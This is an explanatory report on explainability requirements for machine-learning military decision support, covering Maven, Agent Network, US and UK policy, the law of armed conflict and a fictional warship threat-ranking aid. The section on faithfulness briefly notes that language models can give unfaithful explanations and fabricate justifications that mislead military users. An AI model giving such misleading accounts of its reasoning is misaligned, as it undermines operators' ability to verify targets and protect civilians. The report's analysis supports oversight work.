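# Explainability requirements for machine-learning systems in military decision support

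## Military decision support systems and why their reasoning can be hard to see

A military decision support system is software that gives a person information, rankings or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use such software to plan supply and maintenance, to watch the sky and the sea, and to choose targets and the weapons to use against them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees.

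Instead of writing rules by hand, developers of military decision support systems now often give a program a large number of examples and let a training procedure adjust it until its outputs fit. The result is called a learned system. Nobody wrote down its decision logic, meaning the steps and weights by which it gets from its inputs to its output. An officer who asks why a learned system has marked an aircraft as dangerous may therefore find that no one, including the manufacturer, can explain it.

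### From sensor data to a human decision

Military decision support systems take in data from radars, satellites, drones and listening equipment. Software finds objects in the data, merges reports that seem to concern the same object, and puts the result on a map. It may then forecast what an object will do next, rank objects by danger, or propose responses. A person looks at the screen, asks for more information if there is time, and decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the outputs into descriptions, forecasts and recommended actions. One system may supply any or all of them.

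Before the user sees anything, the software has combined some sensor reports, discarded others and left some objects off the screen. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a system for prioritising targets influences which potential targets its user notices at all. An explanation that covers only the final recommendation can therefore leave out the step that mattered most.

An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision support system, can attack without a person acting on its output. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 describes it as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as quoted in *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a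 decision support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard only if they can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this safeguard.

The boundary between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm than their definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence missile system, which has a manual mode, where an operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. Changing the mode moves the same equipment from one category to the other. CSIS argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike should count as an autonomous weapon once it can do this without an operator.

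### Four kinds of system

Wood and colleagues complain that people argue about "military AI" as if it were one thing, when a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. What an operator needs explained also depends a good deal on whether the system labels images, ranks threats, proposes strikes or writes text.

The best-known object recognition software comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Its computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite and drone video, and each one appears on screen in a yellow box for an analyst to confirm or reject. Analysts see these boxes in Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir that combines many kinds of intelligence on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that one US command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The main reason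 for automation is the volume of data. An executive at the satellite firm Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images.

A box on a screen gives little information, though. It shows that a vehicle is there, but not who is inside. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi recounts an incident from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Labels can also be wrong in ways that the screen does not reveal. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red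 Cross, gives the example of software for finding temporary command centres. If its training data poorly reflect local religious or cultural practices, it may misinterpret a peaceful gathering as enemy activity.

Threat ranking is older, but there is less public evidence of learned versions in service. Warships already carry computer-based threat evaluation, but The Naval Review, a British professional journal, has described operations rooms as much like those of the 1980s, with people still putting most of the picture together. In 2021 the Royal Navy tried two newer aids during a missile-defence exercise. STARTLE gave operators alerts and recommendations about the air picture, and SYCOIEA evaluated threats to the ship and the wider force and matched weapons to them (Scott, 2021). In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defence, according to *Pentagon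 looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026).

Research models show what a learned ranking might look like. In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Tasdemir and Atan (2026) used a neural network to turn radar and sensor data into threat scores and reported a correlation above 95%. Such a figure measures how closely the network's scores match the ones it was meant to reproduce, not whether the aircraft would have attacked.

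Maven Smart System is again the main example of a system that makes recommendations about targets and plans. A user picks a detected target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven in a US Army corps matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Planning aids for slower work are at an earlier stage. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed them for ammunition resupply and for the 72-hour cycle in which air staffs plan daily sorties.

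*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and that a senior official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That averages about one target every four minutes, around the clock. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, since many people work in parallel. CSIS maintains that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing that September warned of the opposite.

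The newest systems use large language models, programs trained on very large bodies of text that can answer questions and write prose. Inside Maven they let a user question uploaded documents, ask about the battlefield in ordinary English and build assistants for particular jobs. An agent goes a step further and carries out a task of several steps on its user's behalf. On 25 June 2026, the date MeriTalk gives, the Pentagon announced a set of such tools called Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The official release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". (The Department of War is the Defense Department's current name.)

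Agent Network is therefore decision support by the usual definition, but its output is unusually hard to explain. Each option that reaches the commander results from a series of searches, selections and summaries, and an error in any of them can affect it. A Defense Department security official not directly involved in the programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

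### A fictional warship

In a hypothetical case, a warship patrols a narrow sea beneath several airline routes. Its radar detects an unidentified aircraft, and a decision support system, which the crew call the aid, estimates how likely the aircraft is to be hostile.

The aid takes in the aircraft's speed, height and course, and any recent change in them. It also takes in whether the aircraft has answered the ship's electronic identification signal, whether it is flying along a known airway, whether the ship has detected a military radar transmitting from it, and intelligence reports about enemy activity in the area. The aid outputs a probability between 0 and 1 that the aircraft is hostile, and updates it as reports arrive. The display lists all unidentified aircraft in order of that probability.

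An operator watches the list, and the air warfare officer uses it to advise the captain. The aid does not control any weapon, and only the captain may order the ship to fire. Other people depend on the aid at other times: engineers who maintain it, testers who must judge whether it is fit for sea, and investigators if something goes wrong.

### Readable rules and unreadable weights

Suppose first that the aid is built from rules. One rule might raise the probability to a stated level if an aircraft is approaching, is below a certain height and has not answered the identification signal. An engineer can find out why an aircraft is at the top of the list by looking up which rules applied, and can predict what would happen if the aircraft climbed. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give a simpler example, a formula that calculates an aircraft's range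 from its fuel and speed.

Now suppose that the makers trained a neural network on recordings of past flights. A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$h = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results from one layer become the inputs of the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and constants to bring the final output closer to the right answers in the recordings.

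A small version with ten inputs, two layers of fifty units and one output has 3,151 of these adjustable numbers. An engineer can print all of them, but they are hard to interpret because the aircraft's height enters fifty different sums, each of which mixes it with the other nine inputs, and the results then enter fifty more. How much height affects the final probability therefore depends on the other inputs. No single weight corresponds to "descending towards the ship", and ordinary training rewards accuracy, not an arrangement that a person could follow. Networks that recognise objects in video commonly have millions of weights, and large language models have billions.

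Nadibaidze and colleagues note that rule-based systems always give the same output for a given input, but a neural network whose weights no longer change can usually do that too. The difference is that an engineer has no short way to say why the network gave a particular output, or what it will give for an aircraft unlike those in the recordings it was trained on. Blanchard and Bruun treat this "black box" problem as covering both the opacity of such systems and the shortage of methods for telling when they might fail.

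An officer may not have time to follow the reasoning of even a rule-based aid. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers 25 nautical miles in three minutes, during which the officer must also try to reach it by radio, monitor other aircraft and brief the captain. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* describes such decisions as having "critical and demanding timelines" and relying on limited, uncertain knowledge. If the aid has two hundred rules with exceptions to one another, an engineer can trace its answer in an afternoon, but for the officer its reasoning is effectively as hard to follow as a neural network's. John Babick, writing in CIMSEC's *Future Tech* in July 2026, raises a related worry on behalf of a destroyer's second-in-command: whether sailors will trust onboard AI enough to use it, but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves. Publishing the rules does little to build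 that trust or to prevent overreliance.

### What it means to explain one output

Suppose the aid gives one aircraft, track 27, a high probability of being hostile. People might then ask for several different things whose names are easy to confuse.

Transparency is access to facts about a system, such as its data, design, limits and current state. An officer using a decision aid might learn that its makers trained it on flights over northern waters, or that one of the ship's receivers is not working. Both facts help the officer judge how far to trust the number the aid gives, but they do not explain how the aid arrived at it.

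Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a system's outputs in terms that a given person can understand and use. For an officer, "approaching fast, outside the airway, no answer to the identification signal" may be enough of an explanation. An engineer looking for a fault needs far more, so the same output can be explainable to one and not the other.

One way to get such an account is to use an interpretable model, whose decision logic a trained person can read directly, as the engineer did with the rules. The other is an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces without making the logic readable. This is usually the only kind of account available for a neural network, and it may be wrong.

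An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output. Suppose the display lists the missing identification reply as the main reason for track 27's high number, but the number came mostly from the aircraft's easterly bearing, because nearly every hostile aircraft in the training recordings came from the east. The explanation is unfaithful even though the aircraft did fail to reply, and an officer who responds by repeating the identification signal is checking the wrong thing. Language models make unfaithful explanations harder to spot because their reasons are written in fluent sentences, and CSET lists "fabricating justifications" among the ways they can mislead military users. A faithful explanation can still describe poor reasoning. If the display had listed the easterly bearing as the main reason, the officer would have had a strong reason to distrust the number.

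A system is auditable if people can later reconstruct a decision from its audit trail, the stored record of what happened. For track 27, the record would need to include the sensor reports, the software version and settings, what the screen showed, and what the officer and captain did, all with times. A system with perfectly readable rules is not auditable if it saves nothing, but a network that nobody can read may be, because engineers can feed it the saved inputs and check whether the same number comes out.

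None of this protects the crew in a situation that nobody foresaw. The aid might classify a rescue helicopter as an attacker if its transponder is dead and it is flying low and straight towards the ship to collect a casualty. If neither the designers nor the users foresaw an output or step for a given situation, it is an unanticipated action. Anyone who specifies, builds, tests or audits the aid therefore has to decide what it must explain and to whom, which method can give a true explanation, and what to do about unanticipated actions.

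## Which rules require explanation, and whether testing can replace it

Governments have already decided part of what a decision support system must explain, and to whom. Their rules are spread across treaties, statutes, ministry directives and lists of principles. Which rules bind a particular system depends on whose armed forces will use it, whether it counts as part of a weapon system, and how much harm an error could do.

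Most of these rules bind officials, not companies. The main American and British texts apply to defence ministry staff, so a manufacturer's duty to explain usually comes from a contract or specification. Without such a requirement, the manufacturer may have no duty to explain.

### The American directive

The closest American equivalent to a general explainability requirement is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers, where appropriate, to choose technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

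The phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" is open to interpretation, and the directive's glossary defines neither "explainable" nor "relevant personnel". The duty concerns technologies and data sources, so a developer could try to meet it by documenting how a neural network works in general, without giving a reason for any one output. "Explainable by" personnel means that somebody on the staff can explain the technology, and an engineer ashore might be enough. The phrase does not plainly require any explanation to appear on the officer's screen. The directive also scales the duty to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

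The directive is more specific about the operator's display, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. An operator could know all this about the warship's aid without knowing why track 27 is at the top of the list.

Before most autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify a list of conditions. The list includes understandable displays but not explainability by name. Explainability comes in only through the department's AI ethical principles, one of which requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The directive requires two other officials, the chief AI officer and the under secretary for research, to turn those principles into "concrete, testable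 requirements".

The directive applies only if the software is a weapon system or part of one. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and "systems that are not weapon systems". A program that plans ammunition deliveries is plainly outside it. Maven Smart System and Agent Network are probably outside it too, even though a user can order a strike from Maven's screen.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapon systems, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These include systems that use software for "cuing potential targets to operators" or "prioritizing selected targets", so the directive can apply to decision support inside a weapon system. The warship's aid does something very similar. The explainability clause very probably applies if the navy builds the aid into the ship's combat system, so that its ranking feeds the console from which the crew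 fire, but it may not apply if the same software runs on a separate laptop. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons "with all related equipment" needed for self-sufficiency, so lawyers have to argue the boundary case by case.

The directive's explainability clause applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, but semi-autonomous systems are exempt from the senior officials' review. No senior Pentagon official therefore has to check whether a semi-autonomous aid meets the clause. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the clause still applies.

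### Changes under way in Washington

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of June 2026, calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list explainability. A crew can have full control of the aid, with the ability to switch it off, reset it or narrow the area it monitors, without anyone knowing why it ranked track 27 first. This omission does not repeal the clause in Directive 3000.09, so people who develop weapons for the Pentagon still have to meet it.

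A revision of the directive was due in early September 2026. News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention one, so developers should check the Pentagon's directives website before they rely on the 2023 wording. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. New definitions could also change which software has to be explainable. S.4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would leave that roughly unchanged, since it defines a semi-autonomous weapon almost exactly as the directive does.

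Congress may add its own requirements through the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets much of the Pentagon's policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of "target selection data and logic", give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and let operators intervene or shut them down. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and write the directive's review process into law.

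A duty to record logic could be easy or hard to meet. A rule-based aid could meet it by listing the rules it applied. The maker of a neural network could store the weights, software version and inputs, and claim that these are the logic. An investigator could then use those records to reproduce an error without understanding it.

A provision in the House's draft dealt with decision support more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes it as requiring guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". That would cover Maven, Agent Network and the warship's aid, even if they ran on a laptop. The guidelines' effect would depend on what the Pentagon put in them.

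It is uncertain whether the Senate committee's framework will survive. The House and the Senate each released a version of the bill on 8 December 2026, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two had not yet resolved all their differences. In the House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and on research and testing contain no section matching the framework. They do include a "test and evaluation repository", but the House Armed Services Committee has described this as a register of test facilities, not of failures. The framework could still be in a later title. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the previous year's act has its AI steering committee at section 1535, which is well after the research and testing provisions.

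Advocates have pressed for a firmer result, including the Center for American Progress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). For now, both chambers' proposals are only possible future requirements for developers.

### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers decision support directly. Its scope includes planning aids, software for task allocation and logistics, and software that detects and recognises objects. Ministry staff must apply it from the earliest research to disposal, whether or not the software is connected to a weapon. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review the document at least every two years, so a new version may be close.

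Paragraphs 42 and 59 to 65 contain most of the policy's provisions on explanation. The policy uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The right-hand column applies each paragraph to the warship's decision aid.

| Paragraph | Content | Force | What it could mean for the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Where AI gives an operator "advice", identify other sources of information and where they come from | Should | List the radio calls, other sensors and flight schedules that the officer could consult |
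| 59 | Understanding comes from transparency and explainability together | Statement | Give the officer facts about the aid as well as reasons for its numbers |
| 60 | Nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, so testing is critical | Statement | Show how often the aid was right in trials |
| 61 | Identify each group that deals with the system and work out how much it needs to understand | Must | Cover the operator, officer, captain, engineers, testers and investigators |
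| 62 | Fit explanations to each group's needs | Should | Give the officer a few words and the engineer the technical detail |
| 63 | Provide ways of understanding the system throughout its life, including awareness that it contains AI | Should | Tell each new crew that a learned system produces the ranking |
| 64 | Take account of security, privacy and intellectual property | Must | Decide which details of the training data the crew may see |
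| 64 | If full visibility is impossible, find another way to give enough understanding | Should | If the maker keeps its data secret, supply test results for each region |
| 65 | Understand how the AI behaves alongside other systems | Should | Check what happens when another ship's software supplies the track |

Most of the compulsory wording concerns analysis. A team must find out how much each group needs to understand, but the paragraphs on supplying explanations are only recommendations. Under the ministry's stricter general principle, in paragraph 49, AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". A British team must therefore give these people some understanding of the system and its outputs, but it might satisfy the policy with training, documents and test results, without explaining any individual output.

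Unlike the rest, paragraph 42 does not depend on examining the AI's internal workings. It is meant to show how much the system influences the operator. An officer with a radio, a second radar and a colleague watching the airway has several sources of information besides the aid. But if everything on the officer's desk comes from the same radar that feeds the aid, the other sources will repeat that radar's errors, so the paragraph also covers where the information comes from. An intelligence summary written by another AI system would need the same check.

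The policy also allows a team that cannot comply to tailor the requirements, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. In its cover note, the ministry calls the policy "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development.

### NATO, the United Nations and the European Union

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under one of them, explainability and traceability, the allies commit to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent". The principle includes no test for what counts as appropriate, so national rules such as JSP 936 have to supply one.

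United Nations texts are broader still. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Separate talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern lethal autonomous weapons, so they do not cover most decision-support systems.

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed explanation requirements, but it exempts military systems. Article 13 requires high-risk AI to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", if a firm sells the same object recognition software to an army and to a border police force, the police version may still have to comply.

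### What the law of armed conflict requires of a commander

The law of armed conflict binds a commander who acts on a system's output, regardless of ministry policy. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to the protocol, while the United States is not but accepts many of the same rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians,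 and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

None of these rules mentions explanation. They place duties on people but don't specify how a commander comes to know what a target is. Commanders have long relied on informants, radar operators and captured maps without knowing exactly how the information was produced. Courts judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

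The duty to verify can still create a need for explanation. Suppose the officer can take five seconds to open a panel showing which reports raised track 27's number. Checking the panel is then feasible, and a captain who fired without asking about it might have to justify that later. Without such a panel, the captain has to verify the target by radio or with another sensor. Using an aid that nobody can explain does not by itself break the law, but it leaves the captain with fewer ways to verify the target.

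An explanation of the aid's number would not be enough for the legal judgement either. The aid does not estimate how many people are on board the aircraft or what the wreckage might fall on, so the captain has to consider both.

States that have joined the protocol must also review whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful to use. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software that only advises. If a state does review such software, the reviewers need someone who can tell them what it does and under what conditions it fails.

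### The case for relying on performance

In paragraph 60 of JSP 936, the ministry challenges the demand for a reason for every output. It writes that people may understand well how a machine-learning system works in general and still find it "difficult or impossible to explain" an individual decision in human terms. It adds, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." On this view, testing shows the overall level of risk, and people can use that to decide whether the benefits justify using the system.

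People accept similar reasoning in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, as the philosopher Alex London pointed out in a 2019 article defending the use of accurate but opaque AI in medicine. Demanding explanations can also lead to more mistakes. If an opaque aid judges 98 aircraft in 100 correctly and a readable one judges 90 correctly, a navy that insists on the readable one will make five times as many mistakes.

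In the 2024 article *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Nathan Wood questions how much explanation would help. Wood argues that many autonomous military systems contain no AI, and that most of those that do are simple enough to explain easily. For the remaining opaque systems, Wood argues, explanations mainly help designers and people tracing faults, and are much less useful to operators. They may even do harm if users conclude that an explainable system is unlikely to be wrong. Wood does not oppose explainability but cautions against overrating it, and puts more weight on how well people and machines work together.

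The claim that most systems are simple has quickly become outdated, because the Pentagon has now put language models and agents into its targeting software. The distinction between people who use a system and people who look for its faults is less outdated, since an officer with three minutes to identify an aircraft would get little help from a diagram of a neural network.

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter position. In 2021, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The proposal does not cover decision support, but the committee's reasoning extends to it. Commanders, not software, must apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and they cannot do so if they cannot foresee the effects of relying on the software.

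The two sides are closer than they appear. The Red Cross wants people to understand and foresee a weapon's effects, and good tests can provide much of that knowledge without anyone inspecting the model's weights. For example, a captain who knows that the aid is right about 98 aircraft in 100 in these waters can foresee a good deal. The two sides disagree mainly about situations that the tests did not cover, and about what people are owed when something goes wrong.

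### Rare events and changed conditions

Test scores can hide rare failures. Suppose testers run the aid on 10,000 recorded tracks and it gets 9,800 right, a score of 98%. Ten of the tracks were rescue helicopters with dead transponders, and it got all ten wrong. Getting them right would have raised the score only to 98.1%, a difference few people would notice.

Testers can avoid this by scoring rescue helicopters separately, but only if they think to do so. If a faithful explanation shows that the aid relies heavily on low height and a missing identification reply, a tester with some experience of the sea will soon ask about rescue helicopters. The ministry concedes in paragraph 73 of JSP 936 that developers are unlikely to be able to identify every possible input outside a system's intended design, so paragraph 60 cannot mean that tests will reveal everything. For the rarest events, no affordable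 number of trials would give much assurance.

Testing is harder to rely on with language models because a staff officer can type any question into an assistant like those in Maven, and the documents it searches change every day. A good average score on test questions is therefore weak evidence about any single answer, and the officer may do better to check the documents behind it.

Changed conditions are harder still for anyone who relies on tests alone. An extreme version of the aid might treat every aircraft from the east as hostile and ignore everything else. If 95 of every 100 hostile aircraft in the recordings came from the east, tests on similar recordings would show that the aid catches 95% of them. If the enemy then moved most of its aircraft to an airfield in the west, so that only 20 in 100 came from the east, the aid would catch only 20%. The testers could not have predicted this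 drop from the original score, which was correct for the conditions in which they measured it.

An engineer who saw bearing listed first in a faithful explanation would have known what to investigate. A tester who thought to rotate the recordings, so that the same flights approached from the west, would have found the fault without an explanation. Both methods can uncover this kind of weakness, and explanation is most valuable when it helps testers decide what to test.

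American policy requires both explainability and testing. Directive 3000.09 has an explainability clause and also requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use. Monitoring would help in the airfield example, though perhaps slowly. A crew seldom learns whether an aircraft that turned away was hostile, so evidence that the aid has become unreliable may take months to build up.

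Relying on test performance instead of explanations also requires money for testers. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work as anticipated. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If that happens, officials will find it harder to argue that thorough testing makes up for missing explanations.

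### Answering for an error

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The battery's classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq, the aircraft's identification equipment was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had little outside information to check the system against.

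The case gives some support to each side. Engineers had written the criteria, so investigators could read them and identify which were too loose. With a trained network in the same role, investigators would have needed experiments to find out what made the Tornado look like a missile. But readable criteria did not prevent the deaths of the two airmen, because the battery's crew had to decide almost at once and had no time to study them.

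After an accident, a test record can show that officials had good grounds for putting a system into service and that a captain acted reasonably in trusting it. Under the *Galić* standard, that may be enough to clear both of criminal blame. But the record cannot show why the system was wrong about one particular aircraft. Wood's argument favours explanation here, because investigators look for faults and can use explanations to find them.

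JSP 936 requires teams to name in advance who is accountable for each agreed use, so the ministry will know who must answer for the error if the aid misidentifies an airliner. But that person may not have had any real chance of preventing it. A captain who could see that the number rested mostly on the aircraft's bearing had a reason to doubt it. If the captain saw only "0.94" and an excellent test record, there was much less reason to doubt the number, and it would be harder to blame the captain for firing.

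The rest of the fleet may be carrying the same software. Under paragraph 91 of the British policy, staff must withdraw a system that is behaving outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The reviewers then have to decide when to return it to service. If they can trace the error to bearing, the makers can retrain the aid and test that fault directly. If nobody can find the cause, the reviewers can only run further general trials, like those the aid passed before the accident.

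## Working out what each user needs to know and writing it as a requirement

The requirement "the system shall be explainable" is too vague to build to or test against. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a particular group understand a particular thing, in a given context and for a given goal. The requirement does not specify the group, the thing to be understood, the context or the goal. JSP 936 requires British teams to work out what each group needs to understand, but does not prescribe a method.

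One workable procedure is to list the users, the decision each one takes and the time available for it, then work out the questions each user must answer, and only then state what the system must show. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) followed a similar order in *Case Study*, a report for Australia's defence department on a planned system that would let one person manage many uncrewed vehicles. Their checklist starts with the military context, then the decisions the AI supports, then how it works with its operators. The six experts they interviewed included two of the report's own authors, so a team that copies the checklist should also put its questions to serving operators.

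### From the list of users to the display

The list of users should include people who never operate the aid. On the fictional warship, the captain may hear about track 27 only from the air warfare officer, and an investigator may first see the aid's output months later.

Listing users' decisions helps limit what the display shows. If nobody can name a decision that a piece of information would affect, it probably doesn't belong on the screen.

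The time available for reading an explanation has to be worked out from a time budget for the whole task. An aircraft 25 nautical miles away and closing at 500 knots leaves the crew 180 seconds. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to notice and report it, two radio warnings with pauses for a reply take 80, briefing the captain takes 20, and the captain needs 30 to decide. That leaves 30 seconds for everything else, including the other aircraft, so the officer can spare perhaps 10 to read an explanation. A helicopter at 90 knots takes almost 17 minutes to cover the same distance, so the same officer could read much more.

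Identifying users' questions takes some care because "why?" is ambiguous. An officer who asks why track 27 is ranked first may want to know why it is above track 31, which requires a comparison of the two aircraft. Or the officer may want to know why it has moved up from fifth in the last minute, which requires a history of track 27.

For the warship, the procedure might produce this table:

| User | Decision | Main questions | Time | Form of answer |
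|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which aircraft to report first | Why is this one at the top? Are the sensors working? | 5 seconds | Threat level, a few words of reasons, sensor warnings |
| Air warfare officer | What to advise the captain | What is the evidence for and against? What can I still check? | 10 seconds if the aircraft is fast, minutes if it is slow | Evidence on both sides, with current readings |
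| Captain | Whether to fire | How far can I rely on this? What would show that it is wrong? | 30 seconds | Spoken summary, including any check not yet made |
| Legal adviser | Which checks the crew must make before relying on the aid | What does it leave out? When does it fail? | Days before the patrol, minutes during it | Written list of inputs, known failures and conditions of use |
| Tester | Whether to accept the aid for particular waters | Which inputs change its output? Where does it go wrong? | Weeks | Results by region and aircraft type, and a way to alter inputs and run it again |
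| Investigator | What caused an error, and whether other ships should stop using the aid | What did it calculate? What did the crew see? How did training lead to this? | Months | Stored inputs, software version, screen recording, training records |

The captain's questions are harder to answer than the operator's. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, points out that if software labels something a tank, an operator can check the label against the sensor data. A commander can't check in advance whether a plan will work. Even the result proves little, since the best available plan may fail and one based on a false pattern may succeed. The crew can confirm Track 27's speed and course, but they cannot observe what its pilot intends. The captain therefore needs to know what the estimate of intent assumes and which new fact would change it most.

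A legal adviser works mostly before the patrol, deciding what the crew must confirm and in what order. The research system that Gaetjens and colleagues used as their model has a display for these checks. It takes the operator through nine required steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before a weapon can be released.

### What naval officers asked for

The US Navy began asking its officers these questions after two disasters. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an attacking Iraqi aircraft, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. The Navy then set up a research programme on decision-making under stress, which designed an experimental aid for air defence.

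Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, describes interviews about this aid with seven commanding officers and nine tactical action officers, who direct a ship's fighting on the captain's behalf. They ranged in rank from O-2 to O-6 (lieutenant junior grade to captain) and had served 18 years on average. They looked at designs for seven windows, one of which showed the evidence and assumptions behind several explanations of what an aircraft was trying to do.

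The officers wanted to see less when the aircraft was fast. One commanding officer would use the evidence window for a slow helicopter, but would concentrate on alerts and recommended responses for a fast aircraft. Another might not look at the aid at all if the aircraft was fast. The officers also differed in where they would start. Of the eleven who described how they would use the whole screen, five would start with the analysis, three would start with the aid's ranking or recommendation and then look for support, and three were reluctant to use the aid as intended. A display that forced everyone through one sequence would have suited fewer than half of them.

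Four in five preferred to see the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed) in a separate box from the recommended actions. Several disliked tick marks beside the rules already met, because a full set of ticks could encourage a crew to open fire too early. That concern is a good reason to test a step-by-step legal display like the Australian one with crews before requiring it.

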